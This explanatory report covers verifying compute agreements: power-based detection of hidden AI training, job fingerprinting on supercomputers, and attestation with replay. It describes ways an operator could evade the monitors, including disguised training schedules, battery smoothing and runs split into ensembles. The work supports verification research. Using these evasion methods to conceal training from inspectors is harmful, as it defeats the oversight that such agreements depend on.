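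Finally, the inspector has to be able to reach the processor's power cable. The H200 in both studies is a plug-in card with a separate power cable, but a probe on that cable misses the current the card draws through its slot. The hall's H100s sit eight to a server on a shared circuit board, with no separate cable for each. Baker and colleagues warn that measuring individual chips precisely may require a new server design, with an extra component between each of thousands of chips and its power supply. Kimpson and colleagues expect that agreements will rarely allow such close access, and that inspectors will more likely have to meter a rack or the whole building's supply.

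## Metering the power of a whole data center

Inspectors can clamp a meter around the building's incoming power cable without opening a server. The meter records only the total, so it loses most of the detail that a probe on a single processor picks up. But the power swings of training become clearer as the number of accelerators grows, because they all raise and lower their power at the same time.

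### Why a building's power follows the training cycle

Suppose each of the hall's 10,000 accelerators varies its power by 200 watts. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically varies by 200 × √10,000 watts, or 20 kilowatts. If they vary in step, the total changes by 2 megawatts, a hundred times as much. Chatbot servers mostly vary independently, since each handles its own conversations. Accelerators in a training run vary in step, because none can start the next iteration until all have exchanged gradients.

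An AI accelerator draws close to its maximum power while it computes and can fall close to idle while it communicates. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA published power readings from a large training job on H100 servers in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025). *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating.

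Most of the variation in the power readings from the H100 job was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second). The hall's hidden run updates its weights every 1.5 seconds, so its power draw would vary at about 0.67 hertz.

The rhythm drifts because every iteration waits for the slowest accelerator. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier studies of real runs in which one weak component could slow a job throughout, while overheating chips or congested network links could cut its speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shift the speed by another 1–2%. A test that looks for one exact frequency therefore soon loses the signal.

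The shared rhythm could also help inspectors detect runs split between sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains that when one job spans several campuses, the power of each campus follows the same iteration clock. Inspectors who compared recordings might then recognize that two jobs that look legal separately are parts of one illegal run. This would not work for sites that exchange updates only occasionally, because they don't need to synchronize their iterations.

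### The simulated data center

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a facility that declares inference but may be training. Their model of a training run's power draw comes from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) and is based on published measurements. In this model, a run repeats its cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. It computes for 55–80% of each cycle, then its power drops by about 30% while the accelerators synchronize. Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift to the model.

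One large job takes 90% of the facility's peak computing power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The large job is training in half of the recordings and inference in the other half. The small jobs run in both halves, so the detector can't succeed just by finding any rhythm.

The researchers deliberately made inference noisy. They treated it as a single service, although the fluctuations of many independent servers would partly cancel out. In the frequency range they searched, inference's power draw varies more than training's but has no steady rhythm.

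This setup resembles an operator who replaces nearly the whole chatbot service with training. In the hall, an operator might divert only 1,000 accelerators. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run's share of the power to as little as 20% and still detected it every time, but they gave the freed power to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, whose power draw has its own patterns. In a separate test, unrelated work made up half the load, and their classifiers again caught every run. The researchers did not test a run that takes a tenth of a hall full of chatbot servers.

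### Following the rhythm as it drifts

The detector uses a method from sonar and searches for gravitational waves. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping 16-second frames. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, spaced 0.0625 hertz apart. The resulting grid of frequencies and times is a spectrogram.

Each cell then gets a contrast, L. This is the natural logarithm of the cell's strength divided by the median strength in its frame, so a contrast of 3 means about 20 times the median. The software looks for a path through the grid, one frequency per frame, that collects as much contrast as possible without jumping around. Its score is:

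V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the path's row in frame j, and λ is the penalty for moving by one row, which the researchers set to 1. The maximum is over all possible paths.

The grid below is an invented example with three frequencies and four frames. Each cell shows its contrast, followed in brackets by the best total of any path that ends there.

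| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.2 (0.2) | 3.0 (4.0) | 0.1 (4.1) | 0.4 (6.9) |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.4 (0.4) | 0.8 (2.8) | 2.9 (7.5) | 2.7 (10.2) |
| 0.8750 Hz | 3.0 (3.0) | 2.6 (5.6) | 0.5 (6.1) | 0.3 (6.8) |

A path can reach the 0.9375 Hz cell in frame 3 from three rows. Coming from the row below gives 5.6 − 1 = 4.6, with the 1 subtracted for changing rows. Staying in the same row gives 2.8, and coming from the row above gives 4.0 − 1 = 3.0. The software keeps the highest total, 4.6, and adds the cell's own 2.9 to get 7.5.

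The highest total in the last frame is 10.2. Tracing it back gives a path that spends two frames at 0.8750 Hz and two at 0.9375 Hz, with a score of 10.2 ÷ 4 = 2.55. Picking the strongest cell in every frame would have included the isolated 3.0 at the top of frame 2. The cells on that path add up to 11.6, but subtracting the penalty of 3 for its moves leaves 8.6. Staying at one frequency throughout would have given a total of at most 6.8.

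The real grid has about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but the software needs to keep only the best one ending in each cell. A full recording counts as training if it scores above about 0.91, a threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate. One example of inference scored 0.73.

### How well it works, and with what meter

When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker detected every training recording at moderate levels of drift and 96% at the highest level. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% without drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The researchers also built a near-optimal test, which was given the exact statistics of both kinds of simulated load. It detected every training recording, at most four percentage points more than the tracker.

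A modest meter is enough, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second reduced detection just as much, because each reading then combines the high and low phases of a one-second cycle. If the meter filters out fast changes before sampling, it would need about 3.4 readings a second instead of two.

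Detection also depends on the electrical equipment between the accelerators and the meter. When this equipment suppressed at least 90% of the variation near the middle of the searched range, the tracker caught only 45–63% of recordings.

Suitable instruments, called phasor measurement units, already exist. Grid operators widely use them to detect swings of about 0.1–2 hertz, according to NASPI, a North American initiative on precise grid measurement. The units commonly report 30 or 60 times a second, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026).

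### What hiding costs

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, assuming that the operator knew exactly how the detector worked. The detector caught at least 95% of recordings at 43 of the settings. Among the disguises that slowed training, the most effective hid 24% of recordings and made training take 2.6 times as long.

Only one kind of disguise hid more than half of the recordings. Its strongest form hid 73% without reducing the number of tokens processed per second. But the model learned less from those tokens, so it needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. This would extend the hall's hidden run from 17 or 18 days to about 34. Another form hid 55% and needed 267% more computation.

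These learning penalties come from a language model with only 30 million parameters, so the penalty for a frontier model could be quite different. Better tuning already reduced the 93% to 81%.

The detector can also be improved somewhat. A version that adds up the evidence from all paths, instead of using only the best one, raised detection of the strongest disguise from 28% to 36%.

### Adding up evidence over a day

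A day contains 288 five-minute windows. At a 1% false-alarm rate per window, an inspector who acted on the first suspicious window would accuse an innocent operator on about 94% of days. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows to keep the false-alarm rate low over the whole period.

They compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated windows in which the large job is inference. The p-value, p, is roughly the share of these that score at least as high. They convert it into an e-value, e = 1/(2√p), and multiply the e-values of successive windows. A window with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, one with 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one close to 1 roughly halves it. The alarm sounds when the product exceeds 1,000.

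When there is no hidden training, this works like a series of fair bets, because e averages about 1. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching $1,000, however long the game lasts. The inspector can therefore check the product after every window and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate. The product can still grow quickly when the evidence is strong, reaching 1,250 within ten minutes if two successive windows both score higher than all 5,000 comparisons.

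Of 200 simulated runs that used the strongest disguise, the test caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For 25 of the runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so watching for longer would not have helped. Within six hours, the test caught every run that used the other strong disguise. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it raised three false alarms.

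The simulated runs were training from the first minute, but an inspector may watch a hall for weeks before training begins. The product usually shrinks during that time, typically to around 10⁻²⁴ after one day without training, and a disguised run would have to raise it from there to trigger an alarm. The inspector could restart the calculation every day, but each restart would add a new 0.1% chance of a false alarm, or about one false alarm every three years.

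The guarantee also assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. If an ordinary program keeps producing a training-like rhythm, the same error recurs in every window, and multiplying these errors soon produces a false alarm.

### Other loads with the same rhythm

A power meter records when a computer works hard, but not what the work is for. If two jobs draw power in the same pattern, no analysis of that pattern can tell them apart.

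Kimpson and colleagues demonstrated this with five simulated loads that train nothing:

- a job that performs every training step and then discards the update;
- a job that calculates gradients without updating a model;
- a non-AI program that repeats a cycle like that of training;
- a power controller that switches between two levels;
- a chatbot service whose requests arrive at regular intervals.

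Three classifiers used either eight measures of each recording, including the tracker's score, or features of its waveform. All three separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly. They also labeled at least 97% of the recordings of each of the five loads as training.

Faster power readings would not always distinguish training from other work. A probe on a single processor can recognize the optimizer update, but a job that discards its updates also performs that step. Operators have little reason to run such a job, so the greater concern is falsely accusing someone who is running ordinary work. Large batches of offline inference can also have a regular power cycle, as can servers that only process prompts. Power management on a single A100 produced a rhythm of 0.31–0.45 hertz, though such rhythms should partly cancel across many chips.

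The non-AI program is the closest of the five to a scientific simulation, but it is weak evidence about real ones because the researchers made it by smoothing the changes between phases in their model of training. The result shows that a simulation with this pattern would set off the alarm, but not how many simulations have it.

The hall's weather forecast has 14,400 steps. If it finishes in one hour, it runs four steps a second, which is above the range the tracker searches. If it finishes in four hours, it runs one step a second, in the middle of that range. A code may also perform some calculations only every few steps, which adds slower rhythms. But neighboring accelerators exchange little boundary data, so the pauses may be too short to change the building's power much. Only recordings of real codes can show whether the tracker would detect these rhythms.

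The 1% false-alarm rate doesn't apply to the hall, because the simulated facility ran no weather forecasts. If the forecast resembled training, it could set off the accumulated test within minutes. One remedy is to meter the weather and chatbot accelerators separately, if they have separate supplies. A steady rhythm in the chatbot's supply would then be much more suspicious.

Inspectors could also keep a list of each facility's known rhythms, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their instruments. But they might then overlook a training run whose rhythm matched one on the list.

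An agreement that allows training runs below a size threshold creates another difficulty. The tracker would detect these legal runs too, without showing how large they were. Kimpson and colleagues found in their companion study that total energy sets only a loose limit on the amount of computation, so the same meter can't reliably measure a run's size.

### Measurements from a real data center

Few power recordings exist to check the simulation against. Jensen and colleagues note that developers rarely publish them for frontier training on whole clusters. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides recordings of fine-tuning and inference, but from individual GPUs. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) combines measured server recordings into power estimates for whole facilities running inference. That approach could replace the inference model that Kimpson and colleagues had to invent.

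The most useful real recording comes from Dominion Energy, an American utility. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about a year of grid measurements from a data center rated at 100 megawatts. The researchers were investigating swings of 10 to 15 megawatts that appeared after a power line went out of service and looked like a grid fault. The longer record showed that the data center's own load had been rising and falling in the same way before the outage.

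This is good evidence that a rhythm can pass through a building's electrical equipment and still be detected from outside. It also supports the decision to track a moving frequency. The main rhythm was most often 0.2 hertz, but it was 0.7 hertz in the summer of 2024 and 0.4 hertz for part of 2025. It drifted continuously in December 2024 and was steady in 2025.

Mishra and colleagues had a year of precise measurements and could locate the source, but they did not identify the job responsible. The measurements did not show whether the data center was training a model.

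The most common rhythm also lies below the 0.3 hertz at which the tracker starts searching. Nobody appears to have tested whether the tracker would still find it. It might, because a swing that isn't a smooth wave also produces variation at multiples of its main frequency, such as 0.4 and 0.6 hertz.

A smaller hidden run could update even more slowly. If the operator used only 1,000 of the hall's accelerators and kept the same number of tokens per update, each update would take 15 seconds. Inspectors would have to extend the search to lower frequencies, using frames of 160 seconds instead of 16 to capture as many cycles. Reinforcement learning may need a different test, since a run can spend long periods generating text between updates. Kimpson and colleagues studied only training with a regular cycle in the range they searched.

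### Batteries between the accelerators and the meter

Grid operators want data centers to remove these swings because a repeating load can set off oscillations in the grid or damage generators if its rhythm matches one of their natural frequencies. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid standards, named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to cause such oscillations. Cheerla describes a 10-megawatt limit that Southern Company, an American utility, set on swings between 0.1 and 5 hertz.

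An honest operator may therefore have good reasons to install equipment that weakens the inspector's signal. The need is less obvious for the hall, because its accelerators draw at most 7 megawatts in total and could not exceed Southern Company's limit even if they all switched on and off together. The operator might still want to protect the building's own equipment or satisfy a stricter local rule, but an inspector should ask for the reason.

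Some smoothing happens in the accelerators themselves. NVIDIA lets operators of its GB200 systems set a minimum power level, so that consumption falls less between bursts of work. Choukse and colleagues calculated that a minimum of 90% of the accelerator's rated power would increase energy use by 10.5% on the job they recorded. Short peaks can still reach 110%, so power can vary by up to 20% of the rated level. In the closest case that Kimpson and colleagues tested, the tracker detected every run.

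Batteries are a greater problem for the inspector. A battery can charge while the accelerators communicate and discharge while the accelerators compute, which keeps the building's power draw nearly constant. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that enough energy storage would erase the rhythm from their meter's readings, but they did not include any in their simulation.

Such a system need not be expensive. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype for about $3,500. At the same price per watt, equipping the whole hall would cost about $2.5 million. The researchers expect the batteries to last 10 to 60 years, depending on what they are used for.

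Real batteries don't always remove the whole swing. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites a result in which one type of battery system offset only 40–60% of the swing. The published design equation for the prototype by Jensen and colleagues implies a much larger reduction, about 63-fold for a one-hertz swing, which would turn a 2-megawatt swing in the hall into one of about 32 kilowatts. A sensitive meter might still find a regular pattern of that size, but other equipment in the building could easily hide it.

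If the battery serves the whole building or a row of racks, it is better to place the meter between the battery and the accelerators, where the power still rises and falls. Inspectors can also meter the battery itself. It must charge and discharge in time with the training to flatten the load, so its current has the same rhythm.

Choukse and colleagues recommend putting storage inside each rack, partly because this protects the electrical equipment between the rack and the grid. Inspectors would then need a meter in every rack, on the accelerators' side of the battery. With four servers to a rack, the hall would need 313 meters instead of one. That is far fewer than 10,000 probes on individual processors, but inspectors would still need access inside the operator's equipment. They would also have to check each rack for storage on the accelerators' side of the meter.

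## Recognizing simulation codes on scientific supercomputers

A weather forecast can have the same pattern of power use as AI training, so an inspector may do better to check whether activity on the hall's 3,000 weather accelerators matches the forecasting code that the operator named. If it does, the inspector has less reason to suspect hidden training.

Supercomputer centers have a similar problem with their own users. Scientists apply for time to run particular programs, and some then run others. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, mention researchers who mined digital currency on a National Science Foundation machine in 2014. A program's name is weak evidence of what it does, since a user can rename the file. Peisert (2010), in *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines* (HPC means high-performance computing), therefore asked whether a job behaves like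 the programs the user normally runs, the programs the user applied to run, or something the machine must not be used for.

### Messages between processors

The processors of a scientific supercomputer usually exchange data through a standard called the Message Passing Interface (MPI). Logging software can record how many bytes each processor sent to each of the others, and with what kind of MPI call. These records form a communication matrix, with a row for each sender and a column for each receiver.

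Suppose six processors forecast the weather for a region divided into two rows of three blocks. Processors 1, 2 and 3 hold the top row, and 4, 5 and 6 the bottom row. If each block has 40 by 40 columns of air, as in the hall, a processor sends about 0.3 megabytes across each shared edge at every step. The matrix shows the megabytes sent in one step.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To 5 | To 6 |
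|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

With 3,000 accelerators, each block would still have only about four neighbors, so data would appear in about one cell in 750.

Training relies on collective operations, in which all the processors take part. To combine gradients, each of the six processors could send its own to the other five, which would fill every cell off the diagonal. But software often passes pieces of the gradient around a ring, so each processor sends data only to the next one. That fills just six cells, and the matrix looks much like one produced by an exchange between neighbors.

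For the small language model with a 256-megabyte gradient, each processor in the ring would still send about 427 megabytes per update, more than a thousand times what crosses one edge in the forecast. But physics codes that use Fourier transforms can also move a lot of data among all their processors, so large messages don't prove that a job is training.

Comparing matrices directly doesn't work well, because one program can produce several patterns. *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations* (Whalen, Peisert and Bishop, 2012) shows that a molecular simulation communicates differently when the molecules are arranged differently. Researchers have therefore used machine learning to find what different runs of the same code have in common.

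Peisert trained classifiers on ten runs, nine of which used 64 processors, and tested them on nine runs with 256. Describing each processor separately gave poor results. When the software summarized each run as a whole, two of the four methods identified eight of the nine test runs, counting any match to another version or run of the same code as correct. None of the methods identified the ninth, which came from Hypre, a program that solves systems of equations and was missing from the training examples. A classifier that must choose among known codes will mislabel an unfamiliar one, and might well mislabel hidden AI training for this reason.

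### What the larger test held out

Whalen and colleagues had far more data, with 1,681 logs of 29 scientific applications collected by the computing center at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Their software used each MPI call's type, sender, receiver, size in bytes and number of repeats to predict which application had made the call.

The best classifier, a random forest, had an average F1 score of 88.3%. This score combines the share of an application's calls that the classifier recognizes with the share of its predictions that are right, and it is high only if both are. The score was 95.7% for fvCAM, which simulates the atmosphere. The hardest code to recognize was PARATEC, which is used in materials science. The classifier recognized only 63% of PARATEC's calls and often mistook them for calls from programs that do similar mathematics.

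The test held out individual calls but no whole applications. The researchers took a balanced sample of 5% of the data, divided it into five parts, and tested on each part after training on the other four. Calls from the same run could therefore appear in both training and testing. All the fvCAM logs came from 64-processor runs. The 95.7% measures how well the software recognized more calls from codes and run sizes that were already in its training data, which is much easier than recognizing a new version of a code or detecting an unfamiliar program.

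Most errors were confusions between codes of the same mathematical family, and Whalen and colleagues expect software to identify the family more accurately than the exact code. Knowing the family might be enough for an inspector, because a traditional weather model works on a grid, whereas AI training consists mostly of multiplying large, dense matrices. But some of the astrophysics and atomic physics codes in the collection also belong to the dense-matrix family.

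In the workshop slides *Cybersecurity for HPC Systems*, Peisert (2016) reports 95–99% accuracy from combining machine learning with a comparison of the communication patterns. Peisert argues that supercomputers are easier to monitor than ordinary networks because their work is more regular. The hall's weather office should be especially easy to recognize if it runs the same forecast several times a day.

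No recent study appears to have repeated these tests with AI training among the jobs. The logs would also be less trustworthy in the hall, because the operator under inspection controls the logging software. At the laboratory, the suspects were the users, and the administrators controlled the machine. NVIDIA accelerators usually exchange gradients through the company's own library, NCCL, so software that records only MPI calls could miss them. The inspector could count the traffic at the network switches instead, but would not see the names of the calls, which the classifier used.

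### Power signatures of scientific codes

Between 2015 and 2017, Copos and Peisert tried to identify programs from their power use. They put one sensor on the power supply to a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley and recorded the current 120 times a second. The rack ran twelve test programs that imitate scientific codes, 50 times each. Two of the programs finished too quickly to use.

A random forest identified three of the remaining ten programs perfectly, and six had F1 scores above 85%. But it recognized only 3% of the recordings of one program, and it was wrong 83% of the time when it labeled a recording as another program, which sorts integers. Programs that drew a nearly constant current were hard to tell apart.

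Several jobs normally share a rack, so the researchers also imitated this by adding recordings together. Average accuracy fell as they added jobs, although the software still recognized one demanding program about 93% of the time with ten others running. Each program had the same input in every run, which made it easier to identify. The software could identify only programs it had been trained on.

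Copos and Peisert cite studies showing that 10 to 50 applications make up 60–80% of the work at many centers, which may be few enough for an inspector to record a signature for each. The other 20–40% of the work would still have to be explained another way. In a hall with 3,000 scientific accelerators, that share equals 600 to 1,200 accelerators, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in about three and a half to seven weeks.

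Later research covered much larger machines. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) analyzed a year of readings from Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, covering more than 840,000 jobs. Another Oak Ridge project, *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, sorts completed jobs by how their power use changes over time and labels those that fit no existing class "unknown". This avoids the problem that Hypre caused in 2010. But different programs can have similar patterns of power use, so a job in a known class may still come from an unfamiliar program.

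*Comparing Power Signatures of HPC Workloads* (2023) examines both simulations and machine learning on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley, but its purpose is to help computing centers operate efficiently with limited power. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025), Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues used hardware counters on the same machine and found that 81% of jobs were limited more by memory speed than by arithmetic speed. Large training runs spend most of their time on arithmetic, so an inspector might question a job declared as a forecast if it keeps the arithmetic circuits fully busy. But many of the other 19% of jobs were presumably legitimate, and this test alone would flag them too.

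In the same study, jobs limited by memory tended to use more energy than jobs limited by arithmetic over a similar number of GPU-hours. This is a reason not to treat high energy use as a sign of training.

*Minos* (2026) classifies GPU jobs by their power use and by how busy they keep the hardware. Its tests measure the power draw of AMD's MI300X accelerators every one or two milliseconds, about a thousand times as often as the telemetry study by Rahman and Tajdari did. AMD's and NVIDIA's tools measure how busy an accelerator is in different ways, so *Minos* doesn't compare those readings directly. An inspector would probably need separate reference recordings for each manufacturer's accelerators.

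This research mostly aims to save energy or catch careless users. Kimpson points out that earlier studies that identify supercomputer jobs from their power use assume an operator who isn't hiding anything. These studies show that scientific codes have recognizable signatures, but they don't test how easily someone could imitate one.

### Illicit jobs and program files

Software can also learn to recognize unauthorized jobs directly. Zou, Li and colleagues (2019) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory were concerned about attackers using supercomputers to run malicious or profitable programs. Their software, described in *Fingerprinting Anomalous Computation with RNN for GPU-accelerated HPC Machines*, separated illicit from authorized work with more than 95% accuracy on four generations of GPU machines. That figure does not show how many of the errors were authorized jobs flagged as illicit.

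A very simple signature can identify a program if nobody is trying to disguise it. In *An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition* (2021), Jakobsche, Lachiche and colleagues averaged one memory measurement over the second minute of a run, rounded it, and looked it up in a list of known programs. In one example, a Fourier transform program gave 6,000 and another program gave 6,100. Two more programs both gave 7,600 on the first server, so the software had to round less to tell them apart.

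The method's F1 score was above 95% on a collection of 11 programs, but lower when the researchers tested it only on programs or input sizes outside that collection. An operator could probably imitate a signature this simple, so the method would be more useful for sorting honest operators' jobs than for verifying an agreement.

The program file is another source of evidence. In *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024) borrowed a method that security companies use to find altered versions of known malware. The method, fuzzy hashing, calculates a short code from each file. Two versions of the same program have similar codes, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely if a single character in the file changes.

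One study collected 5,333 files from 92 applications at the University of Basel. Function names in the files were by far the most useful evidence. The overall F1 score was 90%. Unlike Whalen and colleagues, the researchers held out 19 whole applications. The classifier correctly labeled 75% of the files from these applications as unknown and mistook the rest for known programs. Some of these errors occurred because one application appeared under two spellings, one labeled as known and the other as unknown.

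The method has a serious weakness for detecting AI training, because people usually launch training from Python and the method cannot distinguish what different Python scripts do. A training run and a script that draws weather maps could look like the same program. The method also fails when the function names have been removed from a file. Even a correctly identified file shows only that the operator has the program, since the accelerators may be running something else.

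### Can power distinguish training from a climate model?

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study had measured the method's false-alarm rate. Later measurements partly address these points.

Gargiulo and Kulp reached their 97% accuracy using current alone. Their non-AI jobs included some difficult cases, such as 16-bit matrix multiplication, which is most of what an AI model does. But each job repeated one simple operation rather than running a full simulation, and none was labeled as double precision.

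Kimpson also ran a classifier on 57 minutes of new recordings of non-AI work, and it raised no false alarms. Some of the non-AI programs in that study had a regular cycle like training's. This result is encouraging, but the classifier was trained on similar programs on the same GPU, and the test was so short that the true rate could still be about three false alarms an hour. Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate is also inconclusive, because their classifier did not rely on power alone.

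These measurements weaken Ansari's claim as it applies to a probe on a single processor, because they show that current alone can distinguish training from many of the basic operations in a simulation. A climate code combines such operations in changing proportions, and nobody appears to have tested one with these detectors. Recording a few complete weather and physics codes on the same GPU would be a fairly easy way to check whether the detectors can also tell those from training.

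It is still unclear whether a meter on the whole building can distinguish simulation codes from AI training. Kimpson and colleagues measured their tracker's false-alarm rate against simulated AI inference, so their result doesn't show how often a climate code would set off a false alarm.

Ansari allows that power could work in combination with other signals, such as the share of a program's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a total. This share is high in AI work, but dense-matrix physics codes, emulated double precision, and any neural network inside a simulation would raise it too.

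### Simulations that contain neural networks

The flame simulation on China's newer Sunway supercomputer is one such mixture. Typically, a trained network replaces a computationally heavy part of the physics calculation, and the simulation runs it at every step. The accelerators then mix forward passes with exchanges of boundary data. They run no optimizer updates, so a detector that looks for those updates should not flag the simulation. Neither study that used a current probe tested this.

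Older power signatures described a whole run, so they could not be used to recognize a new combination of familiar jobs. In *Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads*, Granados, Probst and colleagues instead divided each recording into phases and matched each phase to a known program. They tested the method on 388 recordings of 21 benchmarks. An inspector could apply it to a code that combines physics simulation with a neural network, matching each part to its own signature, provided the sensor is fast enough to separate them.

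The inspector can also calculate how much computation the declared network should need. Suppose the hall's weather model runs a network with a million parameters once for each of its 5 million columns of air at every step. At two operations per parameter, a ten-day forecast with 14,400 steps needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Even at 1% of their peak speed, the 3,000 accelerators would finish this in about five seconds. If their 16-bit circuits were busy for most of a four-hour forecast, the network could not account for that use, and the operator would have to explain what else was running on them.

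Some simulations may continue training their neural network while they run. An alarm would then be correct, but the inspector would still have to find out whether the training was legal and how large the model was. Network traffic can help indicate the size, since a model with a million parameters has a gradient of only 2 megabytes, a hundred-thousandth the size of the hidden run's. Small messages are weaker evidence of a small model if the operator could be compressing the gradients or training only an add-on to a large model.

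### Ensembles of many small jobs

Weather centers often run an ensemble, a group of many forecasts with slightly different starting conditions, to see how uncertain the weather is. If the hall ran 50 forecasts at once, each would have 60 accelerators.

The closest evidence on identifying so many small jobs from their power use is Copos and Peisert's rack experiment, where accuracy fell as more programs ran together. They excluded runs shorter than 32 seconds. An ensemble may be easier to identify than their mixtures because all its members run the same code, but they didn't test that.

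Hiding training inside an ensemble is harder than the number of jobs suggests. At 40% of peak speed, 60 H100s would need about 16 months to perform 10²⁴ operations. To finish in a month, the operator would have to replace about 17 of the 50 forecasts with parts of one training run. Those parts would have to share gradients, whereas separate forecasts rarely need to exchange data. A genuine ensemble would appear in a communication matrix as 50 small blocks with almost no traffic between them, so heavy traffic between blocks would be easy to notice. The members' power use should also vary mostly independently, so a strong common rhythm would be another warning sign, unless the operator had started all the forecasts together.

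Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into small pods and limiting the links between them so that gradients cannot pass quickly enough for ordinary training. An ensemble suits this arrangement unusually well because each member could run in its own pod. With a limit of 10 gigabits a second, a 200-gigabyte gradient would take 160 seconds to leave a pod, over a hundred times as long as a training step in the hall's hidden run. Exporting a ten-day forecast with hourly snapshots of the whole atmosphere would take about two hours over the same link. Some centers could accept that delay or save less data, but a single forecast spread over all 3,000 accelerators would run much more slowly across such links. The limit would also be less effective against training methods that exchange compressed updates only occasionally.

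## Attesting and re-running declared jobs

A familiar pattern of power use or network traffic shows only that a job resembles the one the operator declared. Inspectors can also check the job itself in two ways. In attestation, the hardware signs a statement about the software it has loaded. In replay, inspectors re-run a sample of the declared work and compare the results with the operator's records.

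### What attestation proves

Both methods identify files by their hashes, the short codes described earlier. With a good hash function, it is practically impossible to find two files that have the same one. Suppose the operator declares that an accelerator runs a particular chatbot program, and the inspector has examined that program and kept its hash. Attestation then takes five steps:

1. The chip's maker puts a secret signing key inside the chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check its signatures.
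2. When the machine starts, a small program fixed in the chip hashes the next piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the one after it, and so on. The chip combines the hashes into one value, called a measurement, which later software can add to but not reset.
3. The inspector sends a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip signs the measurement together with the random number and sends both back.
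5. The inspector checks the signature and the number, then compares the measurement with that of the approved program.

The random number prevents the operator from answering with an old reply. A correct reply proves that a chip with a genuine key has loaded the approved software, but it doesn't show what the software did next. This is good evidence if the software can run only one approved model, but a general toolkit such as PyTorch gives the same measurement whether it serves a chatbot or trains a new model. Attestation also covers only the chips that the inspector challenges, so the inspector still needs a complete hardware list.

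The inspector has to trust the company that designed the chip and manages its keys. Current systems also typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. These systems are usually impractical for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that rival states would accept such signatures from each other's suppliers. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by altering only the impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya would therefore treat the accelerators as untrusted and check their output.

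### Recording the traffic

In this design, the inspector puts a network tap on each cable that leaves a group of accelerators. The simplest tap fuses two glass fibers together so that some of the light passes into the second, giving the inspector's device a copy of all the traffic. The device hashes the traffic and sends out only the hashes. The operator stores the traffic and a list matching the hashes to declared jobs. Changing the stored traffic later would change its hashes, so the operator has committed to it without showing it to anyone.

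Weeks later, the inspector can pick some hashes at random. The operator must then load the matching traffic onto computers in an isolated room inside the data center, together with the model and details of the software that produced the answers. These computers check the traffic against the hashes, re-run the job and release a short verdict. Cankaya wants at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All of them must agree before a verdict leaves the room.

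The heavy calculations can still run on ordinary accelerators. A small trusted computer gives the accelerator the prompt but withholds the recorded answer, so a tampered accelerator can't simply return the answer the inspector expects.

The meaning of a failed check depends on how it failed. An operator that can't produce traffic matching a hash has failed outright. If the traffic matches but the re-run gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the job or recorded the wrong software version, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the trusted computers disagree with one another, one of them may be faulty or compromised.

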